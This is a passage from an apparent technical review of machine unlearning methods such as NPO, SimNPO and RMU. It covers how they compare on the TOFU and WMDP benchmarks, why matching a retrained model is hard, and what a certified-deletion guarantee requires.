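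An experiment on training order shows that gradient ascent and NPO behave similarly early in unlearning and differ later. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one dataset, a set of polite refusals, for one pass without a retain loss. With a low learning rate, Llama 2 13B changed very little, and in one of the orders the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 0.475 under gradient ascent and 0.469 under NPO. With twice that learning rate and the same order, Llama 3.1 8B changed much more, and the log-probability fell by 14.9 under gradient ascent and 2.2 under NPO. NPO forgot much less in that run but also did less damage, as the average log-probability of the TOFU answers, which the model was supposed to keep, changed by 0.55 under NPO and 2.50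 under gradient ascent.

NPO and gradient ascent both push the probability of the forget answer towards zero. NPO's loss cannot go below zero, but it approaches zero only as that probability does. The weight in NPO's gradient slows the decline but does not stop it at the probability a retrained model would assign.

### SimNPO

Because NPO measures forgetting relative to the original model, its weight does not depend on how well that model knew each answer. At the start the weight is 1 for every answer, whether the model can recite it or barely knows it. Fan and colleagues argue that NPO therefore puts effort into easy examples and too little into hard ones. When they used NPO to remove 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, its forget quality (the p-value of TOFU's comparison with the retrained model) was 0.81 on the half of the forget set with the longer answers and 0.58 on the half with the shorter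 ones.

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length |y|:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−(β/|y|) log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) − γ)

The margin γ is usually zero. The weight on gradient ascent's gradient then becomes

[2π<sub>θ</sub><sup>β/|y|</sup> / (1 + π<sub>θ</sub><sup>β/|y|</sup>)] × 1/|y|

With β = 2, the part in brackets is 0.90 for an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9, and 0.02 when the typical probability is 0.1. Well-memorised answers therefore get larger steps from the beginning. The factor 1/|y| stops long answers from dominating.

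In Fan and colleagues' own TOFU test, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO and less than 0.00000001 for gradient ascent. Its overall utility was 0.58, close to the retrained model's 0.62. But overall utility is an average, and SimNPO did much worse on the fictitious authors the model was supposed to remember. Its ROUGE-L score on them fell from 0.98 to 0.54, while the retrained model scored 0.97.

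Dropping the reference model also leaves SimNPO with no term to control how far the model drifts from its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points this out, and found that SimNPO sharply reduced utility even with a retain loss. With γ at zero, SimNPO's loss is still lowest when the forget answer has a probability of zero.

### Replacement answers and wrong labels

Another approach is to give the model something else to say. The developer replaces each forget answer y with another answer ỹ, often "I don't know", and trains on it in the ordinary way:

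minimise: average over the forget set of −log π<sub>θ</sub>(ỹ | x)

This loss is lowest when the replacement has a probability of 1, and the steps shrink as the model approaches that point, so training does not run away as it does with gradient ascent. But the loss trains the model towards behaviour that the developer made up. A model that had never seen a TOFU author would normally invent a plausible answer, so one that always replies "I don't know" is easy to tell apart from it. *Negative Preference Optimization* found that models trained this way also gave that reply to common-sense questions.

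For a classifier, the equivalent is to train on wrong or random labels. In a small artificial task with two classes, the same researchers replaced the forget labels with coin flips, which trains the model to predict 50 per cent for each class. The retrained model's predictions depend on the retain set and need not be 50 per cent. Of the methods tested, only plain training on the coin flips failed to come close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set within 1,200 steps.

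Training on a replacement answer may also leave the old answer almost untouched inside the model. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) inserted an unlearned model's internal activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) into the original model and checked whether it could still produce the forgotten name or fact. Their score is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the activations are as uninformative as a retrained model's. One model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes/no questions but less than 0.05 on every other kind, including names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of a yes or a no but has no relation to a person's name, so for names the model learns only to change its output.

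Several methods train the model towards a replacement target and away from the true answer. IdkDPO applies the DPO loss with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. AltPO instead uses plausible invented answers as the preferred ones, which is closer to what a retrained model would do. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the true token's score reduced.

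### RMU: disturbing internal representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which appeared with the WMDP benchmark in 2024, does not use the probability of an answer at all. It works on the activations at a chosen layer. Write h<sub>θ</sub> for the activations in the model under revision and h<sub>ref</sub> for those in the original model. The loss is

average over forget text of |h<sub>θ</sub> − c·u|² + α × average over retain text of |h<sub>θ</sub> − h<sub>ref</sub>|²

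where u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets how far to push and α is the weight on keeping retained text unchanged. The rewarded final state is one in which every piece of forget text produces the same meaningless activations. Later layers then receive nothing they can use to answer a question.

Because both terms are squared distances, the loss cannot fall below zero, and the gradient shrinks as the activations approach their target. That target is unrelated to the activations of a model retrained without the forget data, since a model that had never read a virology paper would still process one as English prose. *TULIP* (2026) describes RMU as making knowledge less accessible, which seems more accurate than calling it deletion. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) objects that RMU provides no guidance on how the model should respond after unlearning,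 and that its practical effectiveness suffers.

### How the methods rank in 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 experiments that introduced NPO, only NPO with a retain loss reached a forget quality above 0.05 on the 10 per cent TOFU task while preserving most of the model's utility. Rankings differ among later comparisons, which included more methods and more tuning. The two comparisons below tested the same eight methods on TOFU and scored each method by the harmonic mean of its scores for forgetting, privacy (how closely membership inference results match those for the retrained model) and utility.

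| Method | *OpenUnlearning*, 2025 | Lee and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| IdkDPO | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose each method's settings. *OpenUnlearning* ran 27 trials per method and picked the best by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. This favoured settings that forgot too much. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.003 for privacy, while the retrained model scored 0.31 for forgetting. Lee and colleagues chose the settings with the best overall result, including privacy, and gradient difference rose from last place to fifth. The first column is closer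 to what a developer could expect without a retrained model, and the second shows what the methods can do when tuned against one.

Adding the measure of internal knowledge to the privacy score moved SimNPO above NPO and left the other ranks unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that a value of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it. Of the eight selected models, only those from AltPO and UNDIAL exceeded this value.

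The most recent comparison on hazardous knowledge is by Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied 12 methods to Llama 3.1 8B and measured the fall in accuracy on WMDP questions and on MMLU questions in the neighbouring subjects of virology, college biology and computer security. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The table gives the results for five of the methods, with each fall as a share of the original accuracy and each perplexity as a multiple of the original.

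| Method | Fall on hazardous questions | Fall on neighbouring subjects | Perplexity, hazardous text | Perplexity, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | 10<sup>72</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 59% | 10<sup>72</sup> | 10<sup>2</sup> |
| NPO | 29% | 16% | 10<sup>31</sup> | 1.1 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 23% | 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.1 |
| RMU | 48% | 28% | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1.0 |

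Gradient ascent and gradient difference reduced the model's accuracy on hazardous questions to chance, but they also ruined its performance on general text. NPO, SimNPO and RMU barely affected performance on general text but lowered it in neighbouring subjects, which a test on general text would miss. RMU had the best balance here, with accuracy falling 20 points more on hazardous questions than on neighbouring ones.

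Some of these unlearning losses make the model assign real text a far lower probability than uniform guessing would. A rise in perplexity by a factor of 10<sup>72</sup> means that the average loss per token went up by about 166, while guessing uniformly among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.8. NPO raised the loss by about 71, which is also far beyond uniform guessing, even though its weight should have stopped the increase much earlier. One possible reason is that optimisers such as Adam rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which can cancel a weight that is small for all the forget examples at once. RMU raised the loss by about 9, which would take an ordinary loss of 2 or 3 roughly to the level of uniform guessing.

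These results do not carry over reliably to other models. Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method changed the parameters' sensitivity to different kinds of text. RMU barely changed this sensitivity in Qwen3-32B, but in Zephyr-7B it changed sensitivity to neighbouring text at least as much as sensitivity to hazardous text. On WMDP, NPO changed sensitivity to neighbouring text by 12.2 per cent and to hazardous text by 6.1 per cent. On MUSE Books, it changed sensitivity to the forget text by 13.3 per cent and to neighbouring text by only 0.03 per cent. Ataee and Triantafillou do not claim that such internal changes predict visible damage.

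Stopping every method at the same forget loss does not settle the comparison either. Zhao and colleagues matched each method's forget loss to the retrained model's, using a small network that had to forget one class of handwritten digits. The methods still ended with very different predictions and different accuracy on the forgotten class.

### When probability moves to a paraphrase

The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a model chooses among three replies to a question. The wording in the forget set has a probability of 0.6, a paraphrase with the same content has 0.3 and a wrong answer has 0.1. A gradient ascent step of size η on the scores lowers the score of the forget wording by η(1 − 0.6) and raises each other score by η times that reply's own probability. With η = 1, the new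 probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The forget wording has lost more than a quarter of its probability, but the chance that the model gives the right information has only fallen from 90 to 88 per cent. Even if the probability of the forget wording fell to zero, the paraphrase would still be at least three times as likely as the wrong answer, because each step raises the score of the likelier alternative by more.

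In a real network the paraphrase shares parameters with the forget wording, so gradient ascent may make both less likely. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 40 unsafe requests, each with two differently worded answers that complied and one that refused, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the complying answers. They repeated this with six training orders. In two, both complying answers became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording lost probability, and the model could still comply in the other wording. The split appeared after about five passes over the data and was clear by the tenth.

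When M(u; forget set) is computed on the exact answer, it falls in all six cases, so the metric-driven objective improves by a similar amount whether the model has lost the content or only one way of expressing it. Word-for-word measures have the same weakness. In Fan and colleagues' MUSE News experiment, NPO reduced verbatim reproduction of the forget articles from 58.3 to 2.5, well below the retrained model's 20.8. Yet the model's score on questions about the same articles fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, while the retrained model scored 33.3.

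Rewording a question can recover performance that unlearning appeared to remove. *OpenUnlearning* cites an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases of the prompts raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

A model can give a paraphrased answer a low probability and still have the knowledge, since the probability may have moved to some other phrase. *OpenUnlearning* compared 30 models that had learned the TOFU forget set, in a variety of formats, with 30 that had not. The probability of the exact answer ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it 82 per cent of the time, and the probability of a paraphrased answer did so 71 per cent of the time. TOFU's Truth Ratio, which compares the probability of a reworded right answer with the probabilities of similarly worded wrong ones, was the most accurate measure, at 95 per cent. A model that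 has only become less likely to use a certain phrasing can still prefer the right answer to the wrong ones, and the ratio detects that preference.

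## Why the best score is not the retrained model

A retrained model can do well on the forget set without ever having trained on it. How well depends on what the forget set contains. In the simplest case, the developer picks the forget set at random from the training data.

### Random forget sets

To a retrained model, the forget examples are as new as the test data. If they are a random sample of the training data, and the training and test data come from the same source, the model should do about equally well on both. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, put a number on "about":

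P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

Both accuracies are the retrained model's, and |F| is the number of forget examples. The proof treats each forget example as an independent trial that the model gets right or wrong, then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of such trials differs from its expected value by a given amount or more. With 1,000 forget examples, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3 per cent. With only 10 examples, the difference must be 50 points or more for the same 1.3 per cent bound to hold.

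In the earlier accuracy example, the unlearned model had 96 per cent accuracy on the retain set and 10 per cent on the forget set, for a score of 0.86. Suppose the forget set held 1,000 random examples, and a retrained model labels 99 per cent of the retain set and 93 per cent of test data correctly. The retrained model would almost certainly label between 88 and 98 per cent of the forget set correctly, so its score would be close to 0.06. To score 0.86, a model has to mislabel about 800 examples that the retrained model labels correctly without having trained on them.

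When the forget set is chosen at random, its examples resemble test examples, so lowering accuracy on them also tends to lower accuracy on test data. A model could do badly on the forget set and well on test data only if it responded to the forget examples individually, and someone could then identify those examples from its errors.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, look at single examples instead of random samples. They give each example a memorisation score, which is the chance that a model trained on all the data labels it correctly, minus the chance that a model trained without that example does. A typical picture of a cat has a score near zero, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the data. A mislabelled picture has a high score. If the forget set consists of examples with low scores, the original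 model already behaves much like the retrained one on them, so high forget-set accuracy after unlearning is correct.

Their measure of success therefore rewards agreement with the retrained model. It takes the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and the test data, subtracts each difference from 1 and multiplies the results. Suppose the unlearned model in the example has a test accuracy of 90 per cent. It then scores 0.17 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.16. The original model, with 98 per cent accuracy on the forget set, scores 0.95 before any unlearning. (Accuracy is a coarse measure, so this doesn't mean that the original model is free of traces.)

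### An example with one parameter

The same conflict appears in the model y = θx, which is small enough to solve by hand. The retain set has two copies of the point (1, 1), and the forget set has the single point (1, 2). Since x is always 1, the model always predicts θ.

With squared error, dividing by the three examples as before, the losses are

R(θ) = (θ − 1)²/3 and F(θ) = (θ − 2)²/6

The original model minimises R + F, which gives θ = 4/3, the average of the three labels. The retrained model minimises R alone, which gives θ = 1. Gradient difference minimises R − ρF. Setting the slope to zero gives 2(θ − 1) − ρ(θ − 2) = 0, so

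θ = (2 − 2ρ)/(2 − ρ)

The last column of the table is the metric-driven score, with the negative of the average squared error as the performance measure.

| Model | θ | Squared error, retain set | Squared error, forget set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient difference, ρ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Gradient difference, ρ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
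| Gradient difference, ρ = 1.5 | −2 | 9 | 16 | 7 |

At ρ = 0.5, the unlearned model is as far from the retrained one as the original was, but on the opposite side. At ρ = 1 it predicts 0, although no label in either set is below 1. As ρ approaches 2, the solution tends to minus infinity, and for ρ ≥ 2 the objective has no minimum.

The score in the last column equals 3 − 2θ, so lowering θ always improves it. The plain formula, retain-set performance minus forget-set performance, therefore has no best model here. The retrained model scores higher than the original but lower than every model with a smaller θ.

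A run of gradient difference with ρ = 0.5 starts at θ = 4/3 and moves down towards 2/3, passing through θ = 1, which is exactly the retrained model. A developer could stop at that point by watching the retain loss, which in this example is lowest there. But that amounts to minimising R, and the forget term only makes the run reach the minimum faster.

### The output gap in linear regression

In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao and colleagues solve the general case, in which each input is a list of numbers and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. They also add a small penalty on large parameters, (λ/2)|θ|², to the retain loss. The output gap is the difference between the unlearned model's predictions and the retrained model's on the same inputs. For gradient difference, on any set of inputs A, it is

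gap on A = (ρ/n) K<sub>AF</sub> (I − (ρ/n) K<sub>FF</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> e

Here n is the number of training examples, I is the identity matrix, and e lists the retrained model's errors on the forget set (prediction minus label). Each K is a leverage matrix:

K<sub>AF</sub> = X<sub>A</sub> H<sup>−1</sup> X<sub>F</sub><sup>T</sup>, with H = (1/n) X<sub>R</sub><sup>T</sup>X<sub>R</sub> + λI

The tables X<sub>A</sub>, X<sub>F</sub> and X<sub>R</sub> have one row for each input in A, the forget set and the retain set, respectively. H is the curvature of the retain loss, which is large in directions where many retained examples constrain the parameters and small where few do. Because the formula divides by H, a forget example moves the model furthest in the directions that the retained data constrains least.

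Two of these matrices matter most. K<sub>FF</sub>, the forget self-leverage, measures how distinctive the forget examples are once the model has learned from the retained data. It appears in the inverse, so it amplifies the gap everywhere. The objective has a minimum only while ρ/n times the largest eigenvalue of K<sub>FF</sub> is below 1. K<sub>RF</sub>, the retain cross-leverage, measures how much the push on the forget examples changes predictions on the retained ones.

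In the one-parameter example, n = 3 and λ = 0. H is 2/3, both kinds of leverage are 3/2, and e is 1 − 2 = −1. The gap is therefore

(ρ/3)(3/2)(−1)/(1 − ρ/2) = −ρ/(2 − ρ)

which is −1/3 at ρ = 0.5 and −1 at ρ = 1, as in the table. The condition for a minimum becomes ρ/2 < 1, or ρ < 2.

The two kinds of leverage coincide there because all the inputs are the same. Suppose instead that the two retained inputs are (1, 0), the forget input is (0, 1) with label 2, and λ = 0.1. One parameter now affects only the forget example's prediction. The cross-leverage is zero, so unlearning does not change the retained predictions, but the self-leverage is 10, and the objective has a minimum only for ρ below 0.3. The retrained model predicts 0 for the forget input, whereas gradient difference with ρ = 0.1 predicts −1. Testing on retained data would not reveal this error, which is half the size of the original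 label.

For any ρ above zero, the gap on the forget set disappears only if the retrained model already predicts the forget labels exactly or its errors on them happen to cancel out. Zhao and colleagues derive similar formulas for other methods. NPO and SimNPO multiply the forget errors by their weights, and projection changes the leverage, but neither change removes the gap in general.

A developer can also compute the gap from the original model's errors, without retraining. In linear regression this has little practical use, because the same quantities give the retrained model directly. In the one-parameter example, the original model's error on the forget point is −2/3, and the correction (1/3)(3/2)(−2/3) = −1/3 takes θ from 4/3 to 1.

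### Similar forget losses, different outputs

Low accuracy on the forget set is sometimes correct. If the forget set contains every example of one class, a retrained classifier has no examples of that class to learn from, so its accuracy on the class should be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues used this case in the matched-loss comparison described earlier, and measured the output gaps directly in another experiment.

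Zhao and colleagues trained a network with 24 hidden units on 4,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, then unlearned all the images of one digit, between 350 and 490 images. They repeated this for each of the ten digits, with three random starts. Four methods reached zero accuracy on the forgotten digit, with average forget losses between 4.37 and 4.40. They then compared the network's ten raw scores for each image, before conversion to probabilities, with those of the retrained model.

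| Method | Typical difference, forget images | Typical difference, retained images |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Gradient difference | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Projection | 0.509 | 0.440 |

The gap on the forget images was about 58 times larger for projection than for SimNPO, although the two methods had the same accuracy and nearly the same forget loss.

SimNPO came closest because its forget term had almost no effect. With the setting used here, its weights on the forget examples fell to about 0.0001, so the method was minimising little more than the retain loss. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the β settings of NPO and SimNPO, each method behaved as the other had.

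The gaps for NPO and gradient difference are small partly because Zhao and colleagues chose ρ by a cautious rule based on the self-leverage, which gave an average of about 0.0007. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the forget loss does not determine a model's outputs, but weak evidence of how far a stronger forget term would shift those outputs. They did not isolate the cause of the large gap for projection.

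For networks the formula is only an approximation, because it treats the network as linear in its parameters near the retrained model, which is reasonable only for small changes to the parameters. Experiments on MNIST and with a small classifier for CIFAR-10 (a collection of photographs in ten categories) started at the retrained model and followed the solution as a small forget term was introduced. Predicted and actual gaps on the forget set correlated at 0.89 to 0.98, but the predicted sizes were less accurate, with relative errors from 0.25 to 0.84.

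In practice, a developer has to start from the original model. In one MNIST check, a run that started there settled at a different solution, and the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was about zero. For a language model with a billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues could only approximate the leverage. The approximations did not predict the size of the gap, but they ranked the retained examples by how much unlearning would disturb them, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. Simpler measures, such as the size of each example's gradient, ranked them about as well.

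### When the first step goes the wrong way

In the one-parameter regression, gradient difference initially moves toward the retrained model, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found a classifier for which it does not.

In their simplest case, each example lies on one of several separate axes, and every example on an axis pushes that axis's weight w upwards. The loss on an example is e<sup>−w</sup>, a convenient stand-in for the usual loss of logistic regression, and there is again a penalty (λ/2)w². Setting the slope to zero gives w e<sup>w</sup> = s/λ, so a larger s means a larger weight. What s stands for depends on the procedure:

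- for the original model, the share of all training examples that lie on the axis;
- for the retrained model, the share of retained examples that do;
- for gradient difference with equally weighted averages, the share of retained examples minus the share of forget examples.

If 100 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 forget examples lie on one axis, that axis's share is 10.5 per cent for the original model, 11.1 per cent for the retrained model and 6.1 per cent for gradient difference. With λ = 0.1, the corresponding weights are 0.585, 0.606 and 0.407.

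Retraining would raise the weight slightly, because examples on this axis are rarer in the forget set than in the rest of the data, so removing the forget set increases their share. Gradient difference lowers the weight, because every forget example pushes it down. Each step moves the weight further from its retrained value, so on this axis the original model is closer to the retrained one than the model at any later stopping time.

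The reversal happens here whenever the axis has between 2 and 11 forget examples. With 12, w moves in the right direction but much too far, and with 15 or more it decreases without bound. In the extreme case, all the examples in the dataset lie on one axis. Because the examples are interchangeable, the original model already equals the retrained one, with a weight of 1.75. Gradient difference reduces this weight to 0, so the classifier performs no better than chance.

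These results depend on the weight of the forget term. In the case with 5 forget examples, giving the forget average a tenth of the weight would put the solution at about 0.589, between the original and the retrained model. That improves on the original, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone would do better. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only simple models. They show numerically that the reversal persists over a wide range of settings when forget and retain examples lie on different axes but are correlated.

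Training on the retain set afterwards can fail to repair the damage when the loss has more than one local minimum, as a small example from the same paper shows. The training set has five negative examples at −1 on a line, four positive examples at 1, one negative example at 3 and four positive examples at 4. The model has two parameters and cannot classify every example correctly, so the trained model misclassifies the negative example at 3.

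The developer now wants to remove two of the four examples at position 4. Retraining gives the same solution as before, with 11 of the 12 remaining examples right. Under gradient difference, the two forget examples cancel the two that should stay, as if the position were empty. The best solution for this objective gets the example at 3 right and the two remaining examples at 4 wrong, for 10 out of 12. Once the model has settled near this solution, training on the retain set leaves it there. A different weighting of the retain and forget terms would avoid the problem here, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that one can build a similar case for any fixed weighting.

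### Tests against 100 retrained models

To see whether real networks behave this way, the same researchers needed a measure that compares whole distributions of models. They took one from Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, called KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. A classifier's margin on an example measures how strongly it favours the right label over the others. The tester trains many models on the retain set, produces equally many unlearned models, and records every model's margin on one example x. Then

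KLoM(x) = KL(margins from the retrained models ‖ margins from the unlearned models)

A value of 0 means the two sets of margins have the same distribution. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of two gives 2.

KLoM detects a failure that some membership inference tests miss. A model that unlearning has reduced to random guessing treats forgotten and unseen examples alike, so a test based only on telling them apart detects no problem. The model's margins are still far from those of a retrained model, so KLoM is large. However, KLoM requires many models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models for every forget set and found that the results became stable only above about 80 of each.

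The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three sets were random, and the other six contained images with a strong common influence on the model's predictions. For each forget set, the experiments covered 35 combinations of learning rate and running time for gradient ascent, and 48 settings for a version that adds descent on the retain set. The paper reports the 95th percentile of KLoM for every run, because an average can be good even when the results for a few images are bad.

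Most runs either left the model close to the original or broke it. On one set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On a random set, some ascent runs moved closer to the retrained models on the forget images but did considerable damage elsewhere. The best results came on another set, where some descent-and-ascent runs better matched the retrained models on the forget images without breaking the model. Those runs used about a quarter as much compute as retraining to remove 0.2 per cent of the data. SCRUB mostly left the model close to the original.

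With just 10 random images to forget, plain gradient ascent sometimes seemed to succeed, lowering KLoM on those images and keeping it low on the others. But those runs needed a particular learning rate and stopping point, which the researchers could identify only by comparing the results with 100 retrained models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". With a small enough forget set and enough settings, one run will probably come close to the retrained models by chance, and a paper that reports only that run will make the method look reliable.

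They also warn against using MNIST to test unlearning. Many of its images are near-duplicates, so the original and retrained models differ little on forget images even when the forget set is a tenth of the data, and a method can appear to succeed by doing almost nothing. This weakens Zhao and colleagues' MNIST results for random forget sets. It weakens the 58-fold difference less, because that came from removing a whole digit, and in that case the original and retrained models plainly disagree.

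### Why nobody knows when to stop

To avoid pushing the forget loss too high, a developer might try to match the loss that a retrained model would have on each forget example. Finding that loss seems to require retraining, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "missing targets" problem.

The targets also differ from one example to the next. In a blog post about their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues use the Harry Potter books as a forget set. Some sentences mention wizards, and a model that was never trained on the books would predict them poorly. Others describe a man making telephone calls and shouting, which could come from many novels, and a perfectly unlearned model might predict those as well as before. The target for a retained example can also differ from its current loss, because retraining without the books could raise the loss on passages that resemble them.

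Suppose two forget examples both start with a loss of 0.1, and the retrained model would have a loss of 0.3 on one and 4 on the other. If ascent raises both losses at the same speed, the first will be far above its target by the time the second reaches its own. Stopping when the average loss matches the target average, 2.15, leaves the first too high and the second too low. Georgiev and colleagues found this pattern in SCRUB, where examples reached their targets at different times and many then overshot. A single threshold for the whole forget set, such as SAUL's α, has the same weakness.

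Georgiev and colleagues estimate the targets by first fitting a simple statistical model that predicts a network's output on a given example based on which examples were in its training set. In its basic form, this takes a lot of computation, because it requires training networks on many random subsets of the data. The fitted model then predicts what a network trained without the forget set would output, and the developer fine-tunes the original network to match those predictions on both forget and retained examples. Once the outputs match, fine-tuning stops changing the network, so it doesn't keep pushing forget-set performance down.

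On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, this approach came close to the quality of full retraining with a small fraction of the computation, and it beat the existing methods it was compared with. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues agree that the quality is good but doubt that the approach scales when all the computation needed for the predictions is counted. The approach also abandons the metric-driven objective, because the developer now aims for the forget-set performance that retraining would have produced, even if that is high.

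### When fine-tuning has nothing to correct

In linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, setting ρ to zero and fine-tuning on the retain set for long enough will produce the retrained model, because that model is the only minimum of the retain loss. But large networks often have enough parameters to fit all their training data perfectly, and then the retain loss has many minima.

A model with two parameters predicts ax<sub>1</sub> + bx<sub>2</sub>, and its loss has no penalty term. The retained input is (1, 0) with label 1, and the forget input is (0, 1) with label 2. Training from zero on both examples gives the original model, with a = 1 and b = 2, which fits both. Training from zero on the retained example alone gives a = 1 and b = 0, because that example's gradient with respect to b is always zero. Fine-tuning the original model on the retained example leaves b at 2 however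 long it runs, because the error on that example, and therefore the gradient, is already zero.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* that, for linear regression with more parameters than examples, fine-tuning on retained data returns exactly the original model, which still has zero loss on the forget set. This holds whether or not forget and retained examples share features. *SIFU* (2022) makes the same point with another regression example, in which the fine-tuned parameters always depend on where training started.

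Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, consider updates that combine gradient descent on the retain set, gradient ascent on the forget set and random noise. If the original model fits every example perfectly, the retain and forget gradients are both zero, so the update only adds noise. They conclude that low retain loss cannot define successful unlearning in this setting, because the original model's retain loss is already low.

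Block and colleagues instead define the goal as the simplest model that fits the retained data, for instance the one with the smallest parameters. In the two-parameter example, only changes in b leave the retained prediction the same, so the method changes b to make the parameters as small as possible. That sets b to 0 and gives the retrained model. They prove that their method recovers this solution for linear models. For deep networks, they report experiments in which it did better than the methods they compared it with.

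Perfect fit is an extreme case. A language model's loss never reaches zero, and a large model that has seen each text once is far from fitting it perfectly. A penalty on large parameters would also shrink b eventually, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, b loses a thousandth of its value at each step and takes about 700 steps to halve. But the problem does occur in practice. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier to make it forget one class, it still labelled about 92 per cent of that class correctly, while the retrained model got none of it right. Fine-tuning took about 3 per cent as long as retraining.

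### When low performance is the aim

The retrained model is the standard in all these arguments, but it is the wrong one for a developer who wants to suppress knowledge of dangerous pathogens, since a retrained model might still have that knowledge. For this purpose, low performance on the forget set is the right target, and the developer wants a gap from the retrained model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues limit their criticism to removing particular training examples, although they think some of it may extend to removing concepts.

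The reply is sound, but it justifies only as much forgetting as the purpose requires. Once a model answers the hazardous questions no better than chance, raising the loss on them further makes it no less useful to the person asking, but the extra steps can still harm everything else the model does. In the one-parameter example, if the prediction on the forget point only needs to be wrong by 1.5, θ = 0.5 is enough, with a squared error of 0.25 on the retained points. Gradient difference with ρ = 1.5 makes the prediction wrong by 4 and raises that squared error to 9. The developer has to set the limit from a judgement about misuse, because the objective always favours going further.

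## What a deletion certificate requires and which parts are missing

A deletion certificate limits how reliably anyone could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for hiding whether any one person's record is in a dataset.

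### The definition

A procedure has an (ε, δ) certificate if two inequalities hold for every dataset D, every forget set F up to an agreed size, and every set S of possible models:

P(Unlearn(Train(D), D, F) is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(Train(D without F) is in S) + δ

P(Train(D without F) is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(Unlearn(Train(D), D, F) is in S) + δ

Guo and colleagues wrote this for deleting one record at a time. Mu and Klabjan (2024) use the version for whole forget sets in *Rewind-to-Delete*.

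The set S can represent any test. If an auditor has to decide whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining, S contains every model that the auditor would attribute to unlearning. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so an auditor who wrongly flags 1 per cent of retrained models can correctly flag at most about 1.65 per cent of unlearned ones. For auditors who wrongly flag a much larger share of retrained models, the other inequality sets the limit. An auditor who flags half of all retrained models could flag up to 82 per cent of unlearned ones under the first inequality, but the second lowers that limit to 70 per cent.

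The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the auditor can detect at most 2.7 per cent of unlearned models at ε = 1 and 20 per cent at ε = 3, but at ε = 5 this limit is above 99 per cent.

The number δ allows for rare failures. The procedure described earlier removes a record completely in 99 runs out of 100 and does nothing in the other run. If retraining never produces the model from the failed run, δ must be at least 0.01. Researchers commonly ask for a δ of 0.00001.

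The inequalities hold for every S, so they cover tests that nobody has invented yet, and auditors who have unlimited computing power and know every record in D. They also hold for every D and F, so a developer cannot get a certificate by showing good results on one dataset.

It is also not enough for the unlearned parameters to be close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear regression in which each example has its own feature. Training gives a feature a non-zero weight only if its example is in the data. An unlearning method that reduces such a weight from 2 to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the non-zero weight knows that the example was in the training data.

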